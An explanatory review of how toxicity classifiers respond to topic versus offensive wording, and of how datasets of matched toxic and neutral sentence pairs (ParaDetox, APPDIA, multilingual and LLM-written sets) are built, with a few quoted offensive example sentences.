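# Matched toxic and neutral sentences as a test of toxicity classifiers: do they respond to offensive wording or to topic?

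## Why a toxicity score can reflect the subject of a sentence

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns either a label (toxic or non-toxic) or a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic. News sites use classifiers to sort reader comments, social scientists use them to measure hostility online, and developers of language models use them to clean training text and grade their models' output. Toxicity is usually defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, which was for years the standard classifier in research. In some datasets, the term covers only vulgar or profane wording.

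Toxicity, as Jigsaw defines it, doesn't depend on subject matter, so a sneering sentence about a bus timetable is toxic while a calm one about a murder is not. But because of how classifiers learn, they can give a sentence a high score for its topic rather than its wording. Topic here means what the sentence is about, including the people or groups it mentions.

### How a classifier comes by its scores

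Developers collect comments, have people rate them, and train a model to reproduce the ratings. Much of the English training data comes from two collections that Jigsaw released for public competitions. One holds about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue over articles. The other holds about two million comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Ten crowd workers rated each Wikipedia comment, and the majority decided its label. Raters for Civil Comments chose among four answers, from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and a comment is commonly labeled toxic if at least half of them chose one of the two toxic answers. They saw each comment without the one it replied to.

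During training, the model scores a comment, and the training program compares the score with the human label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. This procedure does not use a definition of rudeness. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research initiative, described the toxicity model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. A text can resemble those comments in subject as well as in tone or vocabulary.

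Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) follows Perspective's documentation in reading a score of 0.7 as seven in ten people finding the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum, and because the scores track neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among raters. They also found that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to raters required only one of the two.

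Users turn a score into a label by picking a threshold and calling everything above it toxic. *Digital Guardians* (2025) cites a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 for research with Perspective, and Unitary, the company behind the open classifier Detoxify, suggested 0.7 as a starting point for its own scores. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for cleaning language-model training data, accepts a text outright only if its highest Detoxify score is below 0.1 and rejects anything above 0.5. Its documentation advises raising the 0.1 threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social science text, because such text discusses sensitive topics without being toxic. The higher threshold compensates for the effect of topic on the score.

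### Topic as a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. If abuse is more common in sentences about certain subjects, a model can lower its error by learning to use the subject as a shortcut.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, measured how strongly toxicity clusters by topic in the Wikipedia comments. They used a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to find twenty topics without using the toxicity labels. Eleven topics concerned work on Wikipedia itself (editing, sources, deletions, page layout) and held 58% of the normal comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. In one topic, with top words such as "page", "edit" and "article", 0.4% of the comments were toxic. In six other topics, whose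 top words included insults or the names of religions, nationalities and sexual minorities, an average of 16% were toxic.

The dataset has 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones, so it is easy to work out what topic alone is worth to a model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{topic})}{P(\text{normal}\mid\text{topic})}=\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{normal})}\times\frac{P(\text{topic}\mid\text{toxic})}{P(\text{topic}\mid\text{normal})}.$$

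For comments about Wikipedia business, the right-hand side is 0.106 × 0.18/0.58, or about 0.033, which is a 3.2% chance of toxicity. For all other comments, it is 0.106 × 0.82/0.42, or about 0.208, which is a 17.2% chance. Based on topic alone, the second group is therefore more than five times as likely to be toxic.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then tested whether models learn this. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt into classifiers, each on comments from one group of topics, with the same numbers of toxic and normal comments for each version. When tested on tweets, the version trained only on comments about Wikipedia business caught more of the abusive tweets but also labeled far more of the harmless ones toxic. Its harmless training examples, unlike the tweets, were nearly all about editing an encyclopedia.

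That training set was deliberately lopsided, and the effect was less drastic with the full one. A classifier trained on all the Wikipedia comments got 96% of harmless tweets right, but the skew in topics still lowered its accuracy. When the two researchers removed the normal comments about Wikipedia business from training, accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets, from 35% to 40% on racist ones, and slightly on harmless ones. Changing only the ratio of toxic to normal comments had always improved accuracy on either toxic or harmless tweets and reduced it on the other, so the improvement on both after removing these comments suggests that their topic mattered.

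The shortcut can also involve an identity term, a word that names a social group. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that a polite sentence received a Perspective score of 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man".

### Evidence from newer texts and newer models

The problem came up again when developers used these classifiers on text unlike online comments. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to filter a corpus of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, and tried an existing classifier built on the RoBERTa language model. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to both a newspaper report of a man killing his mother and a Bible passage about tithes and forbidden food. A French text about inscriptions on church bells, largely in capitals, scored 0.97.

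These scores are striking, but they are examples chosen from the top of the range, with no error rate. Topic is also not the only possible explanation. Arnett and colleagues thought the archaic language might explain the Bible passage's score, and the bell inscriptions contain scanning errors and are not in English. The examples do show that a text with no offensive intent can score near the maximum. The team eventually trained its own classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, describes filters that drew on the same team's annotations and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. A rule like this also removes harmless documents from the training data if the filter scores them high enough.

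Language models prompted to judge comments have the problem in a milder form. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at comments that human raters considered harmless but GPT-4o called toxic. Roughly half contained no offensive terms. To test whether topic could be responsible, they added a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments, placing it in a discussion about politics, the workplace or an unspecified topic. Compared with the unspecified topic, "politics" raised the false-alarm rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest shift, from the word "republicans", was about 1.2 points.

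The effect is real but small in these models, all of which have since been superseded. The experiment may underestimate it, because the introduction changes only the setting of a comment. The experiment therefore does not measure what happens when the comment itself is about politics.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. It audits four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that screen what users type and what chatbots answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 21.5% of sentences that mention cisgender people and 38.1% of those that mention transgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6% and 68.3%, respectively. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

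Counting flags by topic cannot show that those differences are due to topic alone. The sentences come from a pool that at least one filter had already flagged, and two students annotated 500 sentences, chosen to over-represent disagreements between systems. More importantly, web sentences about transgender people may differ from those about cisgender people in more than the group they mention. For instance, they may contain more sexual material, which guardrails also target.

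### Holding the topic fixed

Editing the text can show whether a feature itself changes the score. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) demonstrates this with the word "you" rather than with topic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of harmless news comments toxic when they did not contain "you", and 51% when they contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the share rose from 6% to 10%. The word itself may have caused the increase, or comments that address someone may tend to be more quarrelsome. To test this, Yue replaced only "you" with "they" and had the model judge both versions. On clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the share flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the word affects the model's judgments, but most of the false alarms remained without it.

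A matched pair applies the same method to offence. It consists of two sentences on the same subject with nearly the same message, one offensively worded (the toxic half) and one not (the neutral half). For example:

- Toxic half: "The new bus timetable is idiotic garbage."
- Neutral half: "The new bus timetable is badly planned."

Both sentences condemn the timetable. Only the wording differs, so a difference in score should come from the wording. The score gap is the toxic sentence's toxicity score minus the neutral sentence's. If a score were simply the sum of a contribution from topic and a contribution from wording, the topic contribution would be the same for both sentences and the subtraction would remove it.

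The gap between the scores of a matched pair can be hard to interpret, partly because scores cannot exceed 1. Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to anything about violent crime. The toxic half of a pair about a murder trial can then score at most 0.01 above the neutral half, however rude it is. This small gap correctly indicates that the classifier is responding to the topic. But the gap is also close to zero when both halves score 0.02, and in that case the classifier has missed the offence. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the scores themselves as well as the gap.

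The idea of comparing matched pairs is older than toxicity classifiers. Linguists use minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", which differ in a single element, to find out which differences carry meaning. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues brought a similar method to language processing with contrast sets. To make one, experts make small edits to a test example, usually ones that change the correct answer. They then check whether the model's answer changes too. Work on detoxification, which means rewriting offensive text to remove the offence but keep the content, has already produced pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The best-known English collection, ParaDetox, has more than 10,000 pairs, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026).

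### The classifiers now in use

The choice of classifier to test matters a good deal, and the options are changing. Perspective API launched in 2017, was free, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026 and stopped taking new usage requests in February. Jigsaw will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

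The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify. It was trained on the Jigsaw competition data, so switching to it does not avoid any topic skew in those comments. Its model card, *unbiased toxic roberta*, warns that the model will probably label comments with swearing or insults as toxic, whatever their tone or intent.

Prompted language models are the other replacement. They need no toxicity training set of their own, and the user can define toxicity in the prompt, so two studies with different prompts may be measuring different things. Yue's models flagged far too much, while the prompted model in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility about AI, missed 24 of the 112 posts that human raters had marked toxic. Ten of the missed posts were sarcastic or mildly derisive.

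Perspective's closure makes older score gaps harder to check, but checking them was already difficult long before that because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. Two researchers who submitted the same sentence a year apart may have used different classifiers under the same name. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%.

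Researchers can score both halves of a matched pair on the same day, which gives some protection against changes to Perspective, but the gap between the scores can still change over time. If retraining lowers the scores of neutral sentences about sensitive subjects but not those of insults, the gap widens for every pair that contrasts the two. Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell which version produced an earlier score, and from January 2027 nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run any version. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserve a snapshot of the classifier's behaviour on those texts but can't provide a score for a newly written neutral sentence. For new pairs, they recommend using open models with clear version numbers and, if a language model judges the sentences, publishing its settings and prompt.

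## How people write matched pairs

Rude sentences are easy to find online, but someone has to write the polite versions. Nearly all existing pairs come from research on detoxification, which uses them to train models. For that purpose, a rewrite only needs to be inoffensive, fluent and close in meaning to the original. Anyone who uses the pairs to test a classifier also needs to know who wrote the neutral sentences, what instructions they followed, and which sentences they gave up on, because these affect how to interpret a difference between the classifier's scores for the two sentences in a pair.

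### The ParaDetox procedure

Most later collections follow the procedure that Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues described in *ParaDetox* (2022). Logacheva and colleagues had crowd workers on the platform Yandex.Toloka check one another's writing, which was faster and cheaper than the expert review used for an earlier dataset of informal and formal sentences.

The toxic sentences came from the Jigsaw competition data, Reddit and Twitter, with 7,000 from each. Each sentence was 5 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and had scored above 0.8 on a classifier trained on Jigsaw data.

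Each sentence then went to three workers, who were asked to rewrite it so that it did not sound offensive but kept its meaning. A worker could instead choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offence would change its meaning. Logacheva and colleagues argue that many of the rewrites would be of low quality without this option.

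Workers next compared each rewrite with the original and answered yes or no to whether the two sentences mean the same. This check also caught nonsense, since a meaningless rewrite does not match the original. If a rewrite passed, workers then saw it without the original and answered whether it contained "offenses or swear words".

Three to five people answered each checking question. The researchers combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the true answer by giving more weight to workers who often agree with others. They kept only labels with confidence above 90%.

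The researchers paid workers for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for answering "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker gave the same answer for that sentence. They also banned workers who copied the input, wrote fewer than three tokens or more than doubled the length. These rules probably favour cautious rewrites, since a bold paraphrase is more likely to fail the meaning check.

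The finished ParaDetox collection has 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 toxic sentences, about 1.6 per sentence, and cost $811.55. Workers produced an acceptable rewrite for 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the Twitter sentences, but only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences. As a result, fewer than a quarter of the toxic sentences in the collection come from the Jigsaw comments, which many toxicity classifiers were trained on.

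### What the workers changed

The workers mostly kept their edits small, although nobody told them to. They made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, where one change means deleting, inserting or replacing one or more adjacent words. The average sentence length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 words, so many of the changes were probably deletions.

Logacheva and colleagues also counted the changes that only deleted or replaced a common swear word. In the paper's table of edits, these made up 2.9% of changes for Jigsaw, 28.1% for Reddit and 22.1% for Twitter. (The running text gives 22% for Reddit and 30% for Twitter, which does not match the table.) The share of rewrites with such a change can be higher, because a rewrite can contain more than one change. Multiplying each percentage in the table by the average number of changes per rewrite gives an upper limit of about 4% of rewrites for Jigsaw,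 38% for Reddit and 31% for Twitter.

Some of the remaining edits simply replace an insult rather than subtly rewording the sentence. The researchers used a short list of swear words, with five basic words and their variants, and do not name ordinary insults such as "idiot" and "moron" among them. In one Jigsaw pair, a worker changed "so why would anyone believe this moron?" to "so why would anyone believe this person?" The swear-word figures leave out pairs like this, so they are a lower limit on how often a single crude or insulting word separates the two halves. Other edits, such as corrected apostrophes, had nothing to do with offence.

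Logacheva and colleagues also tried finding pairs instead of writing them. They searched ParaNMT, a large collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation, for pairs in which a classifier judged one sentence toxic and the other neutral. This gave about 500,000 candidates. Workers checked a random 6,000 for toxicity and meaning and approved 1,393, or 23%. The two sentences in these pairs differ in 2.54 places on average, nearly twice as many as in ParaDetox, so any difference in their scores has more possible explanations.

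### Sentences that nobody could rewrite

Workers failed to produce an acceptable rewrite for 40% of the sentences. Some sentences were incoherent, and others had rewrites that failed the checks. The most important group is sentences whose message is itself offensive, such as the *ParaDetox* example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" Replacing "dumb" with a milder word doesn't help much, because the question still implies that the other person is incompetent. Removing that implication would change the meaning, so the pair would no longer isolate the wording. Logacheva and colleagues therefore preferred to leave such sentences out.

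Workers could not rewrite these sentences for reasons other than swearing. One is a claim that feminists can't be good mothers or wives, and it contains no rude word to remove. Another is a question about how students of colour can be expected to learn in an environment of white supremacy. Workers abandoned it because they judged that it wasn't toxic, even though the classifier used for selection had scored it above 0.8. The classifier seems to have responded to the topic, but the sentence can't be the toxic half of a pair because it isn't toxic.

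An offensive message can be hard to separate from offensive wording. Workers accepted "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty" as a rewrite of a sentence that began "some idiots", even though removing the insult changed part of the meaning. But no worker found a way to rewrite a sentence that called certain people too stupid to do otherwise, probably because the insult was its main point, whereas it was incidental to the first sentence.

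The remaining sentences are short, detached from their conversation, and rudely worded, with a message that someone could have put politely. Many contain swearing for emphasis or passing name-calling. Sentences whose whole point is contempt are rare, as are those that express prejudice in civil language. A classifier could therefore do very well on ParaDetox while missing most politely worded hostility. The selection also affects what the pairs can show about topic, because hostile claims about social groups, where topic and offence are hardest to separate, are among the sentences most likely to drop out.

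### Rewrites by trained sociolinguists

Crowd workers might give up on sentences that a specialist could handle. Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022), in *APPDIA*, hired three expert sociolinguists at $30 an hour. The researchers collected comments that moderators had removed from 14 Reddit forums and that a classifier had marked as offensive, and stored each one with the comment or post it replied to. Their definition of offensiveness covered insults, hate speech and threats of violence as well as swearing.

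The linguists first tried a local change, deleting or replacing the offensive words. If that was impossible or the comment was still offensive, they made a global change, paraphrasing it more freely. They discarded comments that were already inoffensive or that they could not make inoffensive without changing the intent. They produced 1,981 pairs from about 5,800 comments, a yield of 34%. ParaDetox had a higher yield with crowd workers, but it used different comments, and moderators had already judged the comments in this study bad enough to remove.

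Even a linguist's rewrites could change the message. One comment called for protesters to drag a politician out of his home and put him on public trial. The rewrite, "Protesters should go for a public trial", removes the violence, which was part of what the commenter proposed. Another comment used an expletive to ask what backward country someone lived in. The rewrite, "What country do you live in?", turns an insult into a request for information. A score gap on either pair would reflect a change in the message as well as the wording.

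Atwell and colleagues report a BLEU score of 60 between the rewrites and the originals as evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. A high score shows that the linguists changed few words, but deleting a single "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning and would hardly lower the score. The ParaDetox procedure is stronger on this point because people compared the meanings directly.

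*APPDIA* also shows that the sentences people give up on are spread unevenly across topics. Political forums supplied 1,299 of the 1,981 pairs, and the two forums about gender supplied only 37. The gender forums had less traffic, and Atwell and colleagues add that the comments moderators removed there were often too toxic to make inoffensive while keeping their intent. A classifier's average score gap on these pairs therefore mostly reflects how it scores comments from political forums.

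### From English to fifteen languages

*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) adapts the ParaDetox procedure for use in other languages. Researchers first collect toxic sentences, either from an existing dataset or by searching for obscene keywords. They then translate the workers' instructions and have native speakers correct them. Finally, they set language requirements and quality controls for the workers. The paper applies this procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. Native speakers reviewed 100 random pairs in each language and found fewer than 10% unsuitable.

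Workers could rewrite 79% of the sentences in Ukrainian, 47% in Spanish and 28% in Russian. These differences may come from how the sentences were selected rather than from the languages. The Ukrainian sentences came from a search for obscene words, while many of the Spanish ones came from a hate speech dataset, to which the researchers attribute the lower Spanish yield. They restricted the collection to explicit toxicity because a text with an implicitly toxic message can hardly be paraphrased without changing that message.

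*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) added pairs in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. Two or three native speakers wrote the pairs in each language, rather than a crowd. The paper's narrow definition of toxicity covered vulgar or profane language and excluded deep insults and hate towards people or groups, but the overall message could still be toxic. The neutral sentences in these languages are therefore free of vulgar wording, but a classifier with a broader definition could reasonably still call them toxic.

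The same study compared how people had removed the toxicity in all nine languages, using 1,000 pairs from each. The table sets its results beside the yields of the original collections. (The Spanish sample must include later additions, because *MultiParaDetox* had only 337 Spanish sentences with rewrites.)

| Language | Toxic sentences offered | Sentences rewritten | Deleting | Rephrasing | Inserting |
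|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21,000 | 12,610 (60%) | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Russian | 30,000 | 8,500 (28%) | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Ukrainian | 2,700 | 2,122 (79%) | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Spanish | 720 | 337 (47%) | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 (31%) | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 (43%) | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 (33%) | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 (56%) | 35% | 55% | 10% |
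| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 (72%) | 14% | 84% | 2% |

The editing percentages are rough, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe briefly how each toxic sentence had become its neutral version, then searched its answers for words such as "remove", "replace" and "add". The percentages are not comparable with the swear-word counts in *ParaDetox*, which came from comparing the two texts directly.

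The range from 14% deletion in Chinese to 60% in Spanish still matters for a test. If the writer only deleted words, the score gap between the two sentences shows how much those words added to the score. If the writer replaced "moron" with "person", the gap depends on both words. A slightly rude replacement makes the gap smaller, even for a classifier that responds to offence exactly as it should. Two languages can therefore have different average gaps because their annotators edited differently.

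Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, extended the collection to fifteen languages for a competition. They added 600 pairs each in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The organisers told annotators to rephrase wherever possible and delete only as a last resort. This makes the neutral sentences more natural but adds more new words to each. Dang and D'Elia (2025), who entered the competition, write in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that it covers offensive vocabulary in sentences that still have some neutral content, and excludes sarcasm and coded hate speech.

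This scope also excludes many sentences in the new languages. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote 600 (17%), skipping the others mainly because they were toxic all the way through. For French, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) first classified sentences by whether a person could rewrite them. Among sentences from Reddit, it rejected about half of those with a Perspective score of at least 0.75, but only 22% of those between 0.5 and 0.75. The French annotator then wrote all 600 neutral halves by hand. In Hebrew, a language model drafted the neutral halves and native speakers corrected them.

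The Italian set has more material about social groups than most. For *DETOXIFY-IT*, De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) took 200 misogynistic tweets, 200 tweets aimed at LGBTQIA+ people and 200 Wikipedia comments. They found that hate speech labels didn't reliably show which posts a person could rewrite, because some posts without the label were vulgar expressions of admiration and some with it were too extreme to rewrite. They therefore used Perspective scores to discard the highest- and lowest-scoring tweets. Three native speakers had to agree on every rewrite. In one pair, they replaced a vulgar Italian expression of annoyance with "Ma che noia" (roughly, "what a bore") and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the neutral version still expressed annoyance, as a matched pair requires.

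*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) adds 701 pairs in Tatar. Its annotators were told to change as little as possible, and they recorded what they did to each sentence, which is more reliable than reconstructing the changes afterwards. They rewrote 607 sentences, only deleted words in 60, and did both in 34. About 43% of the toxic sentences were only moderately toxic, and most of these were indirectly offensive, some with racist undertones. Earlier collections had tried to avoid such sentences.

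Many people type Tatar with Russian letters because they lack a Tatar keyboard. In the Tatar set, annotators supplied two neutral versions of sentences written this way, one with Russian letters and one with correct Tatar spelling. These two versions form a control pair, meaning a pair that differs in something other than offence. If a classifier scores them differently, it is responding to spelling, and the toxic sentence should be compared with the neutral version in Russian letters.

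### Pairs in which the message changes

Research on hate speech has produced pairs that look similar but are used to test something different. Most of them are contrast sets, in which a small edit flips the label, for example from sexist to non-sexist in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022). The edits in ParaDetox also flip a label, from toxic to non-toxic, but ParaDetox workers had to keep the message. An editor who flips a hate speech label is free to change the message, and often has to, because a sentence is usually hateful because of what it claims about a group.

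*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these efforts. Over several rounds, trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless entries to fool a classifier, and edited entries to flip their labels. This produced about 15,000 edited entries. Each edit had to be realistic and clearly fit the new label. The edits also had to be as varied as possible and, within those limits, change as little of the text as possible. Annotators often changed the target of a sentence, for instance from "black people" to "the local council". They also turned hostility into praise, negated an attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK"), or quoted a hateful remark to comment on it. In *Call me sexist, but* (Samory and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers also made minimal edits to turn sexist statements into non-sexist ones.

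*People Make Better Edits* (2023) includes a mild example in the instructions it gave two language models for editing sexist messages. In the original tweet, the writer says "I find it weird when girls have ugly handwriting" and finds good handwriting just as weird in boys. The recommended edit changes this to "I find it nice when girls have beautiful handwriting" and compliments boys in the same way. This keeps the topic but changes the writer's opinion. In a pair from ParaDetox, by contrast, someone uses a swear word to praise a ham sandwich, and a worker rewrites the sentence as "Dude ham sandwich is good," which removes only the vulgarity and keeps the opinion.

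A list of swear words would separate the two sandwich sentences but not the handwriting pair, where neither version contains a swear word. A model that recognised sexist opinions but ignored tone would separate only the handwriting pair. Success on one kind of pair therefore does not predict success on the other, and an average score over both would be hard to interpret.

Edits that change the target are especially unsuitable for testing whether a classifier responds to topic. Suppose a classifier flags every sentence that mentions Black people. Given a hateful sentence about them and an edited version about the local council, it will flag the first and pass the second. Both answers are correct, so the classifier scores well by using the shortcut that the test should expose. Negating the attack avoids this problem, because both versions mention the group and the classifier would wrongly flag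 the harmless one. But both versions can be equally civil in tone, so such a pair tests whether the classifier can distinguish the two claims. Anyone reusing label-flipping pairs therefore has to sort them by type of edit first. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* does something similar, using word lists to separate changes to the gendered terms in a sentence from general changes such as an added negation.

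## How language models write matched pairs

A language model can do the crowd workers' job for much less money. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write the neutral halves of 8,276 pairs for $3.39, less than 1% of the cost of ParaDetox. But models refuse to rewrite some sentences, tidy the prose of others, and often turn an angry remark into a courteous one. The effect of these changes and refusals on the score gap depends on which half the model writes and what the researchers tell it to keep.

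### Rewriting a real comment

In the most common design, the toxic half is a real comment and the model writes only the neutral half. Yuan and colleagues followed the ParaDetox procedure but used GPT-4o mini instead of crowd workers. The model rewrote the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, then answered yes or no to whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. The rewrites that passed both checks formed a model-written version of ParaDetox with 19,726 pairs.

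Because the model was checking its own output, the researchers tested how reliable its answers were by comparing them with two automatic measures. These were a similarity score for the two sentences, with a cut-off of 0.70, and Detoxify's toxicity score, with a cut-off of 0.9. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for toxicity but only 0.55 for meaning, which matters more for a matched pair.

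When the model refused a sentence, Yuan and colleagues tried again with a longer prompt that told it to produce "respectful, clear, and empathetic communication". The neutral sentences produced this way are probably kinder in tone than the rest, so the dataset may mix two kinds of rewrite. Yuan and colleagues dropped any sentence that the model refused twice. They compared this with the ParaDetox workers' option to give up on a sentence, but those workers gave up when removing the offence would change the message, whereas a model refuses when the text triggers its safety training.

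ParaDeHate contains 8,276 pairs made from 11,905 posts in four hate speech datasets. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 4,103 posts, about a third, and a second prompt recovered 474 of them. The remaining 3,629 refusals account for every post without a pair, so going by these figures, no rewrite failed the checks on meaning and toxicity.

Some of the published examples should arguably have failed. One tweet repeats Donald Trump's remark that Congresswoman Maxine Waters has a low IQ and adds racist and sexist insults. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". Another tweet uses a homophobic slur for people who keep certain secrets on Twitter, and the rewrite says they are "not being open". Both rewrites keep the topic but drop or replace what the tweets said about the people they insulted.

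In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used nine open models to write 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They gave the models example pairs and told them to preserve the meaning as far as possible, make the text "completely non-toxic and neutral" and return only the rewritten text. They removed refusals with a classifier trained to detect them.

To choose among the remaining rewrites, they used two measures. Style accuracy (STA) is how far a classifier judges text to be non-toxic, here 1 minus the toxicity score. Similarity compares the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original. The team discarded a rewrite unless it cut the toxicity score by at least half. (The paper uses "STA" for both toxicity and its opposite, but this is the natural reading.) It then ranked the rewrites by

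$$\text{STA}(\text{rewrite})\times\text{similarity}(\text{original},\text{rewrite})$$

and kept the best. An unchanged copy gets a low STA and a refusal gets a low similarity, so both drop out. But the formula can also favour the less faithful of two good rewrites. One with an STA of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.70 gets 0.665, and beats one with 0.80 on both measures, which gets 0.64.

### Writing both halves from a seed sentence

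When language models rewrite real comments to remove the offence, they also tend to clean up slang, typing errors and missing punctuation. In one ParaDeHate pair, a casual tweet about people who "agree with everything I say" becomes a grammatical sentence with a semicolon. A classifier that associates sloppy writing with abuse would score the two versions differently even if it ignored the offensive words.

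*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARATOX, a dataset that reduces this mismatch by having one model write both halves of each pair. The researchers gave Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot from 2023, a seed sentence and asked in separate prompts for a toxic paraphrase and a "polite and completely non-toxic" one. The seeds were 6,514 machine-written statements from the ToxiGen dataset and 14,200 posts from Implicit Hate, a dataset of indirectly hateful and harmless posts. The researchers wanted to approximate a counterfactual, in which only the toxicity of a sentence changes. Since both halves come from the same model, they should be similar in spelling, grammar and fluency.

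The researchers chose Vicuna because two Llama models often refused to write the toxic half. Vicuna produced a usable toxic paraphrase for 88.4% of the ToxiGen seeds and 99.57% of the Implicit Hate seeds, and a usable polite one for every seed. "Usable" means only that the output was not blank, irrelevant or nonsensical. The paper describes no step that compares the two halves of a pair.

That is a weakness, because each half is a separate paraphrase of the seed and can change its meaning in a different way. The seeds make this worse. About half are labelled non-toxic, so their toxic paraphrases have to add hostility. If the seed is a prejudiced claim, the polite paraphrase must either soften the claim or repeat it courteously. Because the prompt uses the word "polite", the pair also contrasts offensive wording with courteous wording rather than with plain wording.

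Another risk is that toxic text from a model may not resemble what people write. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested this by having five open models write toxic versions of the neutral sentences in ParaDetox. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the model versions contained between 293 and 367. The models also relied heavily on a few terms. Qwen3 32B used a single expletive 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

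Pletenev and colleagues then trained detoxification models on each version and scored them on a combination of style accuracy, similarity and fluency. The model trained on human data scored 0.481 and the others 0.428 to 0.459. The loss is modest, but the repetition is a bigger problem for testing a classifier, which could get many of these pairs right by recognising one word. PARATOX used a different model and prompt, so its vocabulary may be more or less varied. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its pairs may not capture the diversity of human rewrites and may carry Vicuna's biases.

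### Keeping the speaker's emotion

A rewrite can remove an insult without removing the anger behind it. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who complains abusively about a slow delivery. An overly polite rewrite leads the customer service agent to mistake the complaint for a suggestion. In a matched pair, an overly polite rewrite would make the two sentences differ in tone as well as in the insult. If the neutral sentence about the bus timetable read "Perhaps the new timetable could be improved", a classifier might give it a low score partly because of its gentle tone.

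The neutral sentences in their dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, therefore have to keep the emotion of the originals. Alibaba's Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each of 5,132 Chinese sentences and dialogues, with instructions to replace the toxic expressions and leave everything else unchanged, including punctuation and emojis. Three native speakers then reviewed the drafts. They discarded 2,856 items as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. Of the remaining 1,567 drafts, they accepted 482 (31%) unchanged and edited 1,085. A second review removed 11 more, which left 1,556.

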